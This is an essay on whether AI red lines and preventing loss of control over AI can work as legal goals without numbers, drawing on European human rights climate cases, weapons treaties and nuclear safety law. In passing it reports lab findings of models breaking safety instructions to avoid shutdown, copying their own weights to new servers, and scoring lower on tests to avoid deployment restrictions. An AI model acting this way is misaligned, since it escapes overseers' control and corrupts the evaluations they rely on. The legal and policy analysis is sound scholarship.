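# AI red lines and loss-of-control prevention as legal protective goals without a number

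## Protective goals and the question for AI

An AI red line is a use or behaviour of artificial intelligence that should be off limits in all circumstances. Preventing loss of control over AI is a wider aim: people should stay able to direct AI systems, correct them and switch them off. Scientists, campaigners and governments have called for both, nearly always without giving numbers. There is no agreed figure for how much control people must keep, or for what risk of losing it is acceptable. This could matter a good deal in law, because a court can more easily judge whether a government's aim is ambitious enough when it can compare that aim with a number.

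European human rights law is a good place to look at the problem because the European Court of Human Rights has recently had to judge States' goals on climate change, which also poses very large risks.

### States' duties under the European Convention

The European Convention on Human Rights is a 1950 treaty that binds the 46 member States of the Council of Europe, an older and larger body than the European Union. Its rights are worded briefly and generally. Article 2 protects life. Article 8 protects private and family life, and judges have long read it to cover serious environmental harm. People who believe a State has violated their rights can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, normally after trying their national courts, and the State has to comply with the judgment.

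A State can violate a right by acting, for example by locking up a journalist, but the Court also recognises positive obligations, which are duties to act to protect people's rights. If a private factory poisons the air in the next street, the State may be in breach because it let the factory run without proper rules. A human rights duty concerning advanced AI would mostly be a positive obligation, since companies build most of the systems. Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the first assessment by a panel of 40 experts under a General Assembly mandate.

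A duty to protect has no natural end, because a State could always do more. The Court therefore leaves each State a margin of appreciation, the range of choices it can make without the judges finding a violation. Abel (2025), in *The European Court of Human Rights and Climate Change*, defends this leeway in climate policy, arguing that the Convention sets only a minimum standard and has to leave room for political differences among very diverse countries. The margin varies with the subject. A State with a wide margin loses only if its conduct is hard to defend on any reasonable view, while the judges examine a State's reasons closely if its margin is narrow.

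A tenancy shows the difference between a goal and the means to it. Suppose a landlord must keep a flat warm in winter. The required temperature is the goal. The choice between a gas boiler and a heat pump concerns the means, and a judge has little reason to interfere with it. A landlord who aims for 14 degrees has set the goal too low, whatever equipment he uses, while one who aims for 20 and delivers 14 has set an adequate goal but failed to meet it. If the lease specifies 20 degrees, the tenant can prove a breach with a thermometer. If it promises only "adequate heating", the tenant can still win, but must first persuade a judge of what temperature is adequate, and the landlord can call an expert to argue that 16 degrees is healthy.

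Lawyers might call the temperature of the flat a protective goal, meaning the level or kind of protection that the responsible party must aim at, as distinct from the measures it uses to get there. In human rights law, the responsible party is a State. "Adequate heating" is a qualitative protective goal, stated in words with no figure that marks success or failure.

Climate law can state its protective goal as a temperature. In its 2024 *KlimaSeniorinnen* judgment against Switzerland, the European Court of Human Rights left States a reduced margin of appreciation over whether to combat climate change and what goals to set, and a wide margin over the means. The 1.5°C limit on global warming helps with the stricter part of that review, because scientists can use it to calculate how much CO2 the world may still emit, and a judge can compare a State's plans with the result.

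There is no comparable unit of human control over AI, and no scientific body publishes how much control is left. The question is therefore whether a court could rely on a phrase like "no loss of human control", without a number, to find that a State aims too low when its laws tolerate too much danger from AI.

### What "loss of control" means

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with guidance from over 100 experts, defines a loss of control scenario as one in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The United Nations panel does not define the term, but it warns that the risk of losing control grows significantly as AI systems gain agency, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking.

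Their glossary has a slightly different ending, "with no clear path to regaining control". If people could stop a runaway system by switching off every large data centre on a continent, they would have a clear path, but a ruinous one. This would count as loss of control under the main text's wording, though arguably not under the glossary's. A workable middle reading is that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it.

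Other definitions differ much more. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the literature and found no consensus. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and this loss need not be permanent. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has a still broader definition, which includes an AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, this definition already covers laboratory cases, reported by the United Nations panel, in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown.

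Stix and colleagues propose instead to grade loss of control by how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard, and perhaps very costly, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as with human extinction. The choice of grade matters for a legal goal because all States are already failing if the goal is to avoid every deviation. A goal of avoiding only the strict form would be unenforceable, since no court would remain to find a breach. A useful goal presumably has to be to prevent bounded loss of control, or the conditions that lead to it.

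Loss of control can also come suddenly or gradually. In a sudden case, a system gets past its monitors, spreads to machines its developer does not run, and defeats attempts to stop it. Such an event has a date, and an investigator could in principle reconstruct it. In a gradual case, ministries, banks and firms hand one decision after another to AI systems, each time for a sensible reason, until nobody can take the decisions back. This may happen without anyone breaking a rule. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such a process, in which AI systems gain more and more economic, cultural and governmental influence.

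The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes gradual loss of control as more likely than instantaneous loss. Yet some of the most careful work on the subject leaves the gradual form aside. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, where AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, where people come to over-rely on them, and deal mainly with the active kind. Active loss can also be gradual, since a system could evade oversight for months. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment because it is too uncertain for their method. A court seeking expert evidence on gradual loss of control would therefore have less to draw on.

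According to Bengio and colleagues, active loss of control requires that AI systems have sufficient capabilities, that they have a propensity to use them harmfully, and that people deploy them in an environment that gives them the opportunity. The possible legal goals differ in which of these three conditions they address.

### Four ways to state the goal

One danger is an AI system that copies itself onto other computers without permission, because switching off the original then no longer switches off the system. Bengio and colleagues report that in at least one laboratory study, a model that had the opportunity copied to new servers the code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) that researchers had presented as its own. Models at that time could not reliably complete other steps, such as passing the identity checks required for a cloud computing account. Such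 findings become outdated quickly. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months.

A State could aim at protection from this danger in at least four ways.

| Form of the goal | Wording for a system that copies itself | What someone has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | People keep control over AI systems and all their copies | Whether people can find, correct and switch off every copy |
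| Prohibition (red line) | No AI system may copy itself without permission | Whether a system has made such a copy |
| Capability threshold | Once a model can copy itself and keep the copies running unaided, its developer must apply set safeguards or halt | Whether the model can do this in tests |
| Risk threshold | The yearly probability that self-copying causes a disaster of a given size stays below a given figure | How probable the disaster is, and how severe |

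The outcome wording allows some copying. Suppose an AI agent puts a copy of itself on a rented server on Monday, and the developer finds and deletes it on Tuesday. Something went wrong, but people regained control easily. They would have to be able to do the same with every copy, so someone would need to know which systems are running and rehearse shutting them down. The United Nations panel finds that human oversight is not yet a measurable requirement with concrete expectations for intervention and reversibility. Unlike a rule about copying, the outcome wording also covers gradual loss of control. Its main weakness is that by the time the clearest proof of lost control arrives, there is little left that a court could order.

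A prohibition looks easier to check. Under a ban on self-replication, for example, a single unauthorised copy is a breach whether or not any harm follows. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, written by members of one of its expert councils, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, lists "No self-replication" as an example but does not recommend it for legislation. The paper distinguishes unacceptable uses of AI by people from unacceptable behaviours, which an AI system must avoid even when they would make a user's legitimate request easier to meet. It argues that a red line should ideally apply in all places and contexts and concern behaviour that is well defined, measurable and obviously unacceptable.

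Self-copying is hard to define in a legal rule. An agent that starts ten more instances of itself to share out a job is copying itself in some sense, but its owner may want it to. A smaller model that a system trains to imitate it is not strictly a copy, but could be just as hard to contain. The rule must also settle whether copying in a laboratory test is a breach. Counting it would punish the people who look for the problem, while excluding it would mean that the first breach that counts happens outside the laboratory, where someone has to notice it. For behaviours of this kind, Russell and the other council members would therefore add checks before deployment, such as a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use.

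A capability threshold allows checks to start before anything has gone wrong. For self-copying, testers break the task into steps and see which ones a model completes. Bengio and colleagues show that in tests the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, two models that are now old did well at obtaining computing power and unevenly at the other steps. However, models increasingly recognise tests. In some experiments they scored lower than usual after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions on their deployment, so a model could cross a threshold without anyone knowing. Capability is also only one of the three conditions for loss of control. A moderately capable model with access to cloud accounts and no monitoring could be more dangerous than a very capable one in a sealed environment. Developers also currently define their own thresholds.

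A risk threshold comes closest to the 1.5°C limit, because it can contain a number. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, so a complete threshold needs both. Suppose a rule says that the chance of self-copying AI killing more than 1,000 people must not exceed 1 in 10,000 a year. If the rule applies to each model separately, and 50 models are exactly at the limit with independent risks, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50, or about 1 in 200. The rule therefore has to specify whether it limits the risk from each model or the total risk to the country.

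Waiting cannot confirm such a small probability either. After *n* model-years without a disaster, the usual statistical rule of thumb gives an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the yearly rate, with 95% confidence. Supporting a figure of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 model-years without a disaster, and this assumes that later models resemble earlier ones, which they will not. A limit of zero does not solve the problem, because science currently cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, as Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the panel, said when the United Nations (2026) released the report.

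A numerical limit would have to rest on expert judgement, and experts disagree widely. Bengio and colleagues report that some consider loss of control implausible while others find even human extinction plausible, and they note that detailed threat modelling is among the evidence still missing. Stix and colleagues decline to give any quantitative estimate of the risk. A limit set on this basis would look like the 1.5°C limit, but a State could defend a wide range of policies by choosing which experts to rely on.

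The four wordings may also not all be goals in the legal sense. Keeping control plainly is one, and so is a ceiling on the risk that a State accepts. A ban on self-copying could be a goal in its own right, if people deserve protection from self-copying systems regardless of what results from them. It could equally be a means of keeping control, like monitoring or limits on server access. A capability threshold looks more like a means, since it mostly determines when safeguards begin. If the Court treated AI as it has treated climate change, a State would have wide freedom to refuse a red line that is a means, but much less freedom to refuse one that is the goal.

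## What the 1.5°C limit does in court

Climate protection also began as a goal without a number. In 1992 States agreed on the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which now has 198 parties. Article 2 sets the objective of stabilising greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that prevents "dangerous" human interference with the climate. This level should be reached soon enough to let ecosystems adapt naturally, protect food production and allow sustainable economic development. Article 2 contains no temperature or date, so a government that wanted to do very little could accept it and argue that the danger was still far off.

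It took about three decades to get from this wording to the figure that courts use today. *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) recounts most of the steps. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave this advisory opinion at the request of the General Assembly.

### From "dangerous" to 1.5°C

The first figures concerned emissions, not temperature. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, 37 States and the European Union had to bring their emissions to an average of 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Each could check whether it had met its own target, but the Protocol gave no way to tell whether the combined cuts would avoid danger.

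In 2010, at a conference in Cancún, the parties to the 1992 convention recognised that holding warming below 2°C above pre-industrial levels would require deep cuts in emissions. They also agreed to consider strengthening this goal, possibly to 1.5°C. A year later, in Durban, they noted a significant gap between their pledges for 2020 and the emissions that would give a likely chance of staying below 2°C or 1.5°C. They could not have described such a gap in 1992, because the convention set no temperature limit.

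The parties to the 2015 Paris Agreement aim to hold warming "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. On a plain reading, 2°C is the limit and 1.5°C is an aspiration. The case for the lower figure grew stronger in 2018, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for 195 member countries, concluded that even 1.5°C was not "safe" for most nations, communities and ecosystems. In Glasgow in 2021, the parties recognised that the effects of climate change would be much smaller at 1.5°C than at 2°C, and resolved to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. In Dubai in 2023, they encouraged one another to set targets in line with 1.5°C.

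Judges may interpret a treaty in the light of later agreements between its parties about its meaning. The International Court of Justice held that the Glasgow and Dubai conference decisions were such agreements, and that 1.5°C was therefore the parties' primary temperature goal. It did so in an advisory opinion, which does not bind States as a judgment does, but which other courts take very seriously.

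In the judges' view, the 1992 objective of avoiding dangerous interference is still the overall purpose of the Paris Agreement. They saw the temperature goal as specifying and quantifying that objective and providing a means of achieving it, so even in climate law the number supports a goal stated in words and does not replace it.

In *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, Rajamani sees good reasons to give 1.5°C more legal weight, including the IPCC's evidence that the effects differ noticeably between 1.5°C and 2°C, but finds the judges' reasoning thin. They did not examine whether the parties had agreed to drop "well below 2°C" or only to take 1.5°C more seriously. Both conference decisions reaffirm the full range, and the parties did so again in Belém in November 2025, four months after the opinion. In a separate declaration, Judge Tladi, who sat on the case,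 offered the stronger argument that the Paris Agreement takes a science-based approach and that, on current knowledge, a main target of 2°C would undermine its purpose.

Reading conference decisions in this way may also have a drawback. *The ICJ and the UN Climate Regime* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), a commentary on the opinion, welcomes the clarity about 1.5°C but warns that governments may find it harder to reach consensus if they expect judges to treat their non-binding decisions as binding interpretations. The same caution could affect any legal goal that develops from repeated declarations.

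### The case against Switzerland

The leading human rights case, *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), was decided 15 months before this opinion, so the European Court of Human Rights could not rely on the opinion. An association of more than 2,000 women, with an average age of 73, and four of its members complained that Switzerland was doing too little to cut its emissions and that heatwaves endangered their health. One of the four had collapsed in her doctor's waiting room on a warm day in August 2015.

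The Swiss courts had dismissed the case without examining its substance, which in itself violated the association's right of access to a court. The Court in Strasbourg rejected the four women's individual complaints because none of them had shown sufficiently intense personal exposure to the effects of climate change, but it let the association proceed on behalf of its members.

It then decided the climate complaint under Article 8, the right to private and family life, rather than Article 2, the right to life. The judges questioned whether Switzerland's failings were life-threatening enough for Article 2 to apply, but left the point open. The principles under the two articles are largely the same, and the judges drew on both. They derived from Article 8 a right to effective protection by the State from serious adverse effects of climate change on people's lives, health, well-being and quality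 of life.

The European Court of Human Rights then considered how much freedom Switzerland had in providing this protection. It said climate protection should weigh heavily against competing interests because scientific evidence showed how climate change affects people's rights, the matter was urgent, and the harm could be irreversible. It also noted that emissions cause harm far beyond the borders of the State that permits them, and that States had generally done too little about the problem for decades.

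These considerations led the judges, in paragraph 543, to distinguish the States' margin of appreciation over goals from their margin over means. They reduced the margin over goals because of the nature and gravity of the threat, and because of a general consensus about what is at stake in protecting the climate through overall reduction targets, in line with the States' accepted commitments to carbon neutrality. The paragraph does not mention the 1.5°C limit, but its reasoning still relies partly on a number, since carbon neutrality means net emissions of zero.

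The Court then described a qualitative protective goal for national climate laws. States must try to prevent greenhouse gas concentrations and temperatures from rising "beyond levels capable of producing serious and irreversible adverse effects on human rights". According to paragraph 547, the Paris Agreement's temperature aims must inform national policy, but they cannot by themselves be the test of whether a State complies with the Convention, because each State has to define its own path to carbon neutrality.

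The reason is that no State controls the temperature of the planet. A thermometer can prove that the landlord breached the duty to heat a flat because the landlord controls the temperature there. But if the world warms by 1.6°C, this does not show whether Switzerland did its part, and if warming stays at 1.4°C, Switzerland may simply have benefited from the efforts of others.

The judges therefore needed a test for the conduct of a single State. Each State must reduce its emissions substantially and progressively, with a view to reaching net neutrality within about three decades. In paragraph 550, the European Court of Human Rights lists what it will examine. The national authorities must have had due regard to the need to:

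- (a) adopt a timeline for carbon neutrality and quantify the emissions that remain available until then, through a carbon budget or an equivalent method, in line with national or global climate goals;
- (b) set intermediate targets and pathways, for instance by economic sector, that can in principle achieve the overall goal in time;
- (c) provide evidence of whether they are meeting these targets;
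- (d) keep the targets up to date, with due diligence and on the best available evidence; and
- (e) act in good time, appropriately and consistently, when they make and carry out the laws and measures.

The judges assess these points together, so a single shortcoming does not necessarily amount to a violation. They also expect States to take measures against the worst effects of warming that can no longer be avoided, to give the public access to the relevant studies, and to have a procedure for taking people's views into account. Points (a) and (b) expressly require figures, and points (c) and (d) presuppose that the State has set some. A judge could apply point (e) and the requirements about public information to a policy that contains no figures.

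### What Switzerland had failed to do

Swiss law required emissions in 2020 to be 20% below their 1990 level. The government itself had found in 2009 that industrialised countries needed cuts of 25 to 40% by that date to limit warming to between 2 and 2.4°C, a weaker goal than today's 1.5°C limit. Switzerland missed even its own target, with emissions between 2013 and 2020 averaging only about 11% below the 1990 level.

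The law also had gaps. In June 2021, voters rejected a revised act that would have halved emissions by 2030. Parliament then set a reduction of 1.5% a year, but only until 2024. In June 2023, voters approved a new Climate Act with a net-zero target for 2050, but it was not yet in force at the time of the judgment, and its intermediate targets apply only from 2031. This left no target in law for 2025 to 2030. The government was to propose concrete measures "in good time", and the judges had difficulty accepting such a promise as effective protection.

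Finally, Switzerland had no carbon budget, meaning an amount of CO2 that it could still emit for a given chance of staying below a given warming. The association had estimated one. Its method was to take the IPCC's budget for the whole world and give every person an equal share from 2020 onwards. With the IPCC's global figure of about 400 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) for a 67% chance of staying below 1.5°C, and with rounded population figures, the calculation is:

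400 Gt × (8.6 million people in Switzerland ÷ 7.8 billion people in the world) ≈ 0.44 Gt

The association compared this budget with Switzerland's planned emissions. If the country cut its CO2 emissions by 34% by 2030 and by 75% by 2040, it would use up the 0.44 Gt by around 2034. It planned to reach net zero only in 2050, so it would keep emitting for about 16 years after using up its share. For an 83% chance of staying below 1.5°C, the budget would be only 0.33 Gt and would last until about 2030.

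The European Court of Human Rights noted these figures but did not rule that Switzerland's budget was 0.44 Gt or that the country had to stop emitting in 2034. It also declined to settle the parties' dispute about various studies of Swiss climate policy. It faulted Switzerland for making no attempt to quantify its remaining budget. The government argued that there was no established method for doing so, but the judges were not convinced. They pointed out that the German Constitutional Court had already rejected a similar argument, and that European Union law provides for indicative emissions budgets. They doubted that any climate framework could be effective without quantifying national limits "through a carbon budget or otherwise".

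They concluded that Switzerland had violated Article 8 because its legal framework had gaps, including the missing quantification, and because it had failed to meet past targets and to act in good time. They did not order specific measures. Switzerland chooses how to comply, under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the member States.

The limit therefore contributed to this result indirectly. It allowed the association to produce a plausible national budget with a short calculation, which made it hard for the government to maintain that no such budget was possible.

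### Five jobs, and which of them need a number

In climate cases the limit, together with the budgets and targets derived from it, serves five purposes. It sets an agreed goal, helps to narrow States' discretion, allows States to divide the effort, makes progress measurable and allows new science to inform the law. Only dividing the effort strictly requires a number. Measuring progress partly requires one, and the other three purposes could in principle be served by words.

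A judge who enforces the 1.5°C limit does not have to decide how much warming is acceptable, because States have already accepted the figure. Switzerland did so in its December 2021 pledge, which committed it to following the recommendations of science to limit warming to 1.5°C. The agreement matters most here, and the 1992 convention shows that nearly all States can also agree on a goal in words. But a number rules out more. A government that plans for 3°C of warming cannot claim to be aiming at 1.5°C, though it could at least try to argue that 3°C is not "dangerous", the term used in the convention.

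National judges have begun to rely on the 1.5°C figure instead of resolving that argument. Rajamani reports that in August 2025 a federal court in Porto Alegre, Brazil, quoted that year's advisory opinion, treated 1.5°C as the standard for State action, and required the authorities to consider climate effects when they license coal-fired plants. An appeal court has since overturned the decision, and a ruling on the merits is still to come, so the case is weak evidence of where Brazilian law will settle.

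Gravity and consensus, the two grounds in paragraph 543, can both exist without a figure. The International Court of Justice also limited States' discretion partly through words rather than numbers. Each State writes its own climate pledge under the Paris Agreement, but the Court held that the pledge must reflect the State's "highest possible ambition", rejecting some governments' argument that they could put whatever they liked in it. The Court also held that States must meet a stringent standard of care because climate change is such a serious threat.

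Yet the same judges tied this standard to the temperature goal by requiring that all the pledges together be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Without such a benchmark, a reduced margin of appreciation might achieve little, because a court could review an aim closely and still be unable to tell whether it is too low.

**Dividing the effort.** Emissions from different countries add up, so calculating each country's share requires a numerical total, which a verbal standard cannot replace. The total does not settle how to divide it, however. The International Court of Justice names historical emissions, level of development and national circumstances as relevant factors, but gives no formula for combining them. Equal shares per person from 2020, as in the Swiss example, leave out everything a country emitted before then, which favours countries that industrialised early. The association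 argued that Switzerland's plans exceeded even this fairly generous allowance.

In January 2026 the Hague District Court ruled on a case brought by Greenpeace and eight citizens of the Caribbean island of Bonaire. It found that the Netherlands was acting unlawfully because its climate policy did not make an "equitable" contribution to limiting warming to 1.5°C. According to Rajamani, the judges cited the advisory opinion in support of the 1.5°C standard. That number is a goal for the whole world, so the judges still had to decide what was "equitable" for the Netherlands.

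If States agree on a complete ban as the protective goal, there is no total to divide up in this way, and each State has to apply the whole ban on its own territory. Some States would have more work to do, for example because more of the relevant companies are based there, but nobody would need to calculate a quota. The lack of a number is therefore a smaller problem for a ban than for a limit on something that accumulates.

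Numerical targets make progress easier to measure. If a government aims for 20% and achieves 11%, there is little to argue about. Numbers also let outsiders check a government's claims. *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* (Wewerinke-Singh, 2025) mentions that the Climate Action Tracker, an independent monitoring project, rates the European Union's commitments as "insufficient" because warming would exceed 2°C if all countries showed similar ambition. The Union has binding targets of a 55% cut in emissions by 2030 and net zero by 2050. A State could therefore comply with EU law and still lose a case under the Convention.

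But a court could establish several of Switzerland's failings without measuring anything, by checking whether the country had a law for 2025 to 2030 and a carbon budget. A court that has only a goal in words can ask many similar questions, such as whether a responsible authority exists, whether it has investigated the danger, whether it reports publicly and whether it acts on its findings. The court would have more trouble with a State that has done all of this on paper but achieves too little.

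Having a number also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. The Paris Agreement's compliance committee can hold a State to account for failing to submit a pledge but not, Rajamani explains, for what the pledge contains. The parties have failed for more than a decade to agree on what features pledges should have. No official body therefore makes the most important measurement under the treaty, whether a given State is promising enough, which is one reason such disputes end up in court.

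**Updating with the science.** The limit has already been updated from 2°C to 1.5°C, and paragraph 550(d) obliges States to keep revising their own targets. Updating depends more on a trusted source of evidence than on a number. For climate change that source is the IPCC, whose reports the participants in the advisory proceedings accepted as the best available science. Numbers do make it easier to see whether an update is a real improvement. The International Court of Justice held that each new pledge must be more demanding than the last, and moving from a 40% cut to a 50% cut clearly meets that requirement if the base year stays the same.

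However, a goal stated in words adapts to new findings more easily than a number does. Governments negotiated for years to strengthen the temperature goal, and they still disagree about how much they have strengthened it. When scientists found that serious harm begins at lower temperatures than they had thought, nobody had to amend the 1992 convention, because the word "dangerous" already covered the new findings.

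### Objections to the limit

Tim Eicke, one of the 17 European Court of Human Rights judges in the Swiss case, dissented on Article 8. He thought the majority had created a new right. The member States had repeatedly declined to add a right to a healthy environment to the Convention, and he believed judges should not add what States had deliberately left out. He also thought that consensus about the stakes was far from enough to justify narrowing governments' margin of discretion, since the Court traditionally gives them wide discretion in difficult technical and social fields, even in simpler matters such as aircraft noise.

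The majority can answer that it relied on the gravity of the threat as well as on consensus, and that this consensus included treaties the States had joined voluntarily. Eicke has a good reply, which is that after Kyoto, States deliberately moved from binding cuts to a system in which each chooses its own contribution. They agreed on the goal, but not on supervision by judges. The later advisory opinion weakens his argument, because the International Court of Justice found that States' choice of contribution is not free. But part of that finding depends on reading a provision about what pledges "will" contain as a requirement, and Rajamani considers it a strong expectation, not an obligation. How much States have agreed to is therefore still disputed, despite the precise figure.

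Eicke also doubted that judges are competent to assess climate targets. Switzerland's latest report under the climate treaties was 297 pages long, and a team of 21 specialists had reviewed an earlier round of its submissions. The Strasbourg court has no comparable team. This did not matter much in the Swiss case, because the judges only had to notice that a carbon budget was missing. It would matter if a State published a budget based on a sharing rule generous to itself and a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C, and the applicants argued that the budget was twice as large as it should be. The court would then have to weigh competing expert evidence, much as it would with a goal stated in words.

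A third group of objections concerns democracy. Eicke warned against using the result of a referendum as evidence of a human rights violation. The Swiss government had told the Court, however, that voters in 2021 rejected the proposed means, not the need to reduce emissions. In 2023 voters approved the net-zero target. This fits rather well with the division between goals and means, under which voters can turn down a particular tax or subsidy, but the State must then find another way to reach an adequate goal.

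In June 2024 both chambers of the Swiss parliament adopted declarations criticising the judgment. They saw no reason to give it further effect because, in their view, Switzerland was already doing enough. The government's account of how it was complying was also contested and came under scrutiny in the Committee of Ministers.

Wewerinke-Singh, who had submitted comments to the Court in the case, argues that the judges eased the concern about democracy by not dictating an emissions target, whereas the Dutch Supreme Court had prescribed a specific reduction in its earlier *Urgenda* judgment. This argument seems right, but a government that has received no figure from the court can more easily declare that its existing policy is sufficient.

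The Court has also declined to extend everything in the judgment to other dangers. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*, a later case about the dumping of hazardous waste, it refused to give associations the access that the Swiss women's association had received. According to Wewerinke-Singh, the Court explained that climate change is a common concern of humankind and raises the question of how generations should share the burden. Critics reply that pollution can also have global and long-lasting effects. Advocates of a comparable duty in another field may therefore not get the same procedural advantages, even if the danger is equally serious.

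One could also object that 1.5°C is a political choice that only looks like a scientific fact. No sudden jump in harm is known to occur at exactly 1.5°C. The IPCC finds that risks increase with every increment of warming, and Eicke himself stressed that every tenth of a degree does damage. The carbon budget involves further choices, because physics does not determine how large a chance of failure a government should accept. Raising the chance of success from 67% to 83% cuts Switzerland's allowance by a quarter. The budget therefore contains the kind of risk threshold that is so hard to set for AI, except that climate scientists can at least estimate the odds.

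This objection is correct, but it applies to many legal limits. Driving does not suddenly become dangerous at 51 kilometres an hour, and a speed limit of 50 is still useful. The figure's political origin even helps courts, because governments negotiated it and the judges did not have to invent it. Still, the objection is a reason to be cautious about Wewerinke-Singh's claim that scientific benchmarks give the duty to protect people an objective basis. The claim holds for the relationship between emissions and warming, but much less for the acceptable level of warming, the odds and the national shares, which governments and applicants mostly argue about.

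The most awkward problem is that the world will probably exceed the limit soon. The IPCC considers it more likely than not that warming will reach 1.5°C before 2040 even if emissions are very low, and Rajamani cites a 2025 estimate that this will happen within about five years. At that point the remaining budget for staying below 1.5°C is zero, and the simple comparison in the Swiss case no longer works. A government could argue that it cannot have a duty to do the impossible. It could also rely on "well below 2°C" instead, and Rajamani suspects that States have kept the full range in their decisions partly to have this fallback.

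If warming passes 1.5°C, the limit could become a level to return to, because temperatures can come down again if the world removes more CO2 from the atmosphere than it emits. A budget could then state how much CO2 each country has to remove. However, the IPCC warns that some of the damage from a temporary overshoot would be irreversible, and that the risks grow with its size and length. Alternatively, courts could rely more on the parts of paragraph 550 that do not depend on a particular temperature, such as a date for carbon neutrality, intermediate targets and timely action. They could also go back to the wording of the 1992 climate convention. A duty to prevent dangerous interference with the climate continues to apply above 1.5°C, because 1.7°C is more dangerous than 1.6°C.

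## Legal goals that work without a number

Weapons inspectors, nuclear regulators and human rights judges all enforce legal goals without a number, although the word "dangerous" in the 1992 climate convention did little to restrain governments. The inspectors, regulators and judges can enforce such goals because other rules settle who interprets the words, who has to prove what, and what happens after a breach.

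### Banning a purpose

Many poisons have ordinary uses. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but the German army also used it to kill soldiers at Ypres in 1915. A treaty that only listed forbidden substances would have to leave chlorine out, and a chemist could evade it by inventing a new poison.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons mainly by purpose. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty.

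This last condition matters because inspectors cannot observe intentions. A waterworks can easily explain why it has fifty tonnes of chlorine, but a laboratory that claims to test gas masks would struggle to explain the same amount. An inspector can see the difference without a legal limit on chlorine.

The treaty does list chemicals in schedules, but these only determine where inspectors look. When attackers poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury with a Novichok nerve agent in 2018, the Novichoks were not on any schedule. Using one as a weapon was illegal anyway, and the member States added them to the schedules in 2019.

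Whoever holds the chemicals must supply much of the evidence. *Information About the Convention*, from India's national authority (NACWC), explains that states must declare their chemical weapons, submit plans for destroying them and pay for the OPCW to verify the destruction. The treaty allowed ten years for this, with one possible extension. The United States took 26 years, finishing in 2023, but everyone could see how far behind it was. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants.

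The member States interpret the treaty together, and an elected council of 41 of them handles doubts about compliance. They can suspend a violator's rights, recommend sanctions or refer the case to the UN Security Council. In practice the consequences can be mild. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up a declared stockpile, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions in the Security Council, and the other members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

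The treaty binds States, so each needs its own law to bind private companies. India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* copies the treaty's purpose-based definition and applies it to Indian citizens abroad and to the foreign subsidiaries of Indian companies. Most of the Act took effect only in 2005.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a very similar ban. States may not hold germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. But the treaty has no inspectorate, and each State mostly judges its own compliance. A State that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused State may have a veto.

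The Soviet Union, which had a veto, greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme after joining the treaty. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Other governments suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft because it thought inspectors would miss violations and expose commercial secrets.

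Inspectors may not account for the whole difference between chemical and biological weapons controls, because germs are also harder to inspect than chemicals. A few cells can grow into a large stock within days, and the same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon. AI models are similarly hard to inspect because they can be copied within minutes onto a drive that fits in a pocket.

A ban based on purpose would suit red lines on how people use AI, such as a rule against using it to design weapons of mass destruction. It fits loss of control less well, because hardly anyone intends to lose control of an AI system and a rule about intentions would miss most of the danger. The law on nuclear accidents is a closer model for preventing loss of control.

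### Preventing an accident that nobody intends

After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the EU's member States agreed on a common safety objective for nuclear installations. Article 8a of *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom* (Council of the European Union, 2014) requires States to ensure that operators design, build and run these installations with the aim of preventing accidents. If an accident happens, operators must limit its consequences and avoid both "early" radioactive releases, which would require emergency measures outside the plant but leave too little time to carry them out, and "large" releases, which would require protective measures that could not be limited in area or time.

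The article specifies no radiation dose or probability. It defines an unacceptable accident by what people can no longer do about it, as the usual definitions of loss of control over AI do. For example, a release is too early if the fire brigade cannot evacuate a nearby village in time, which depends on the roads as well as the reactor.

The objective applies fully to installations that received their first construction licence after 14 August 2014. For older installations, it serves as a reference for "reasonably practicable" improvements, which is a much weaker duty.

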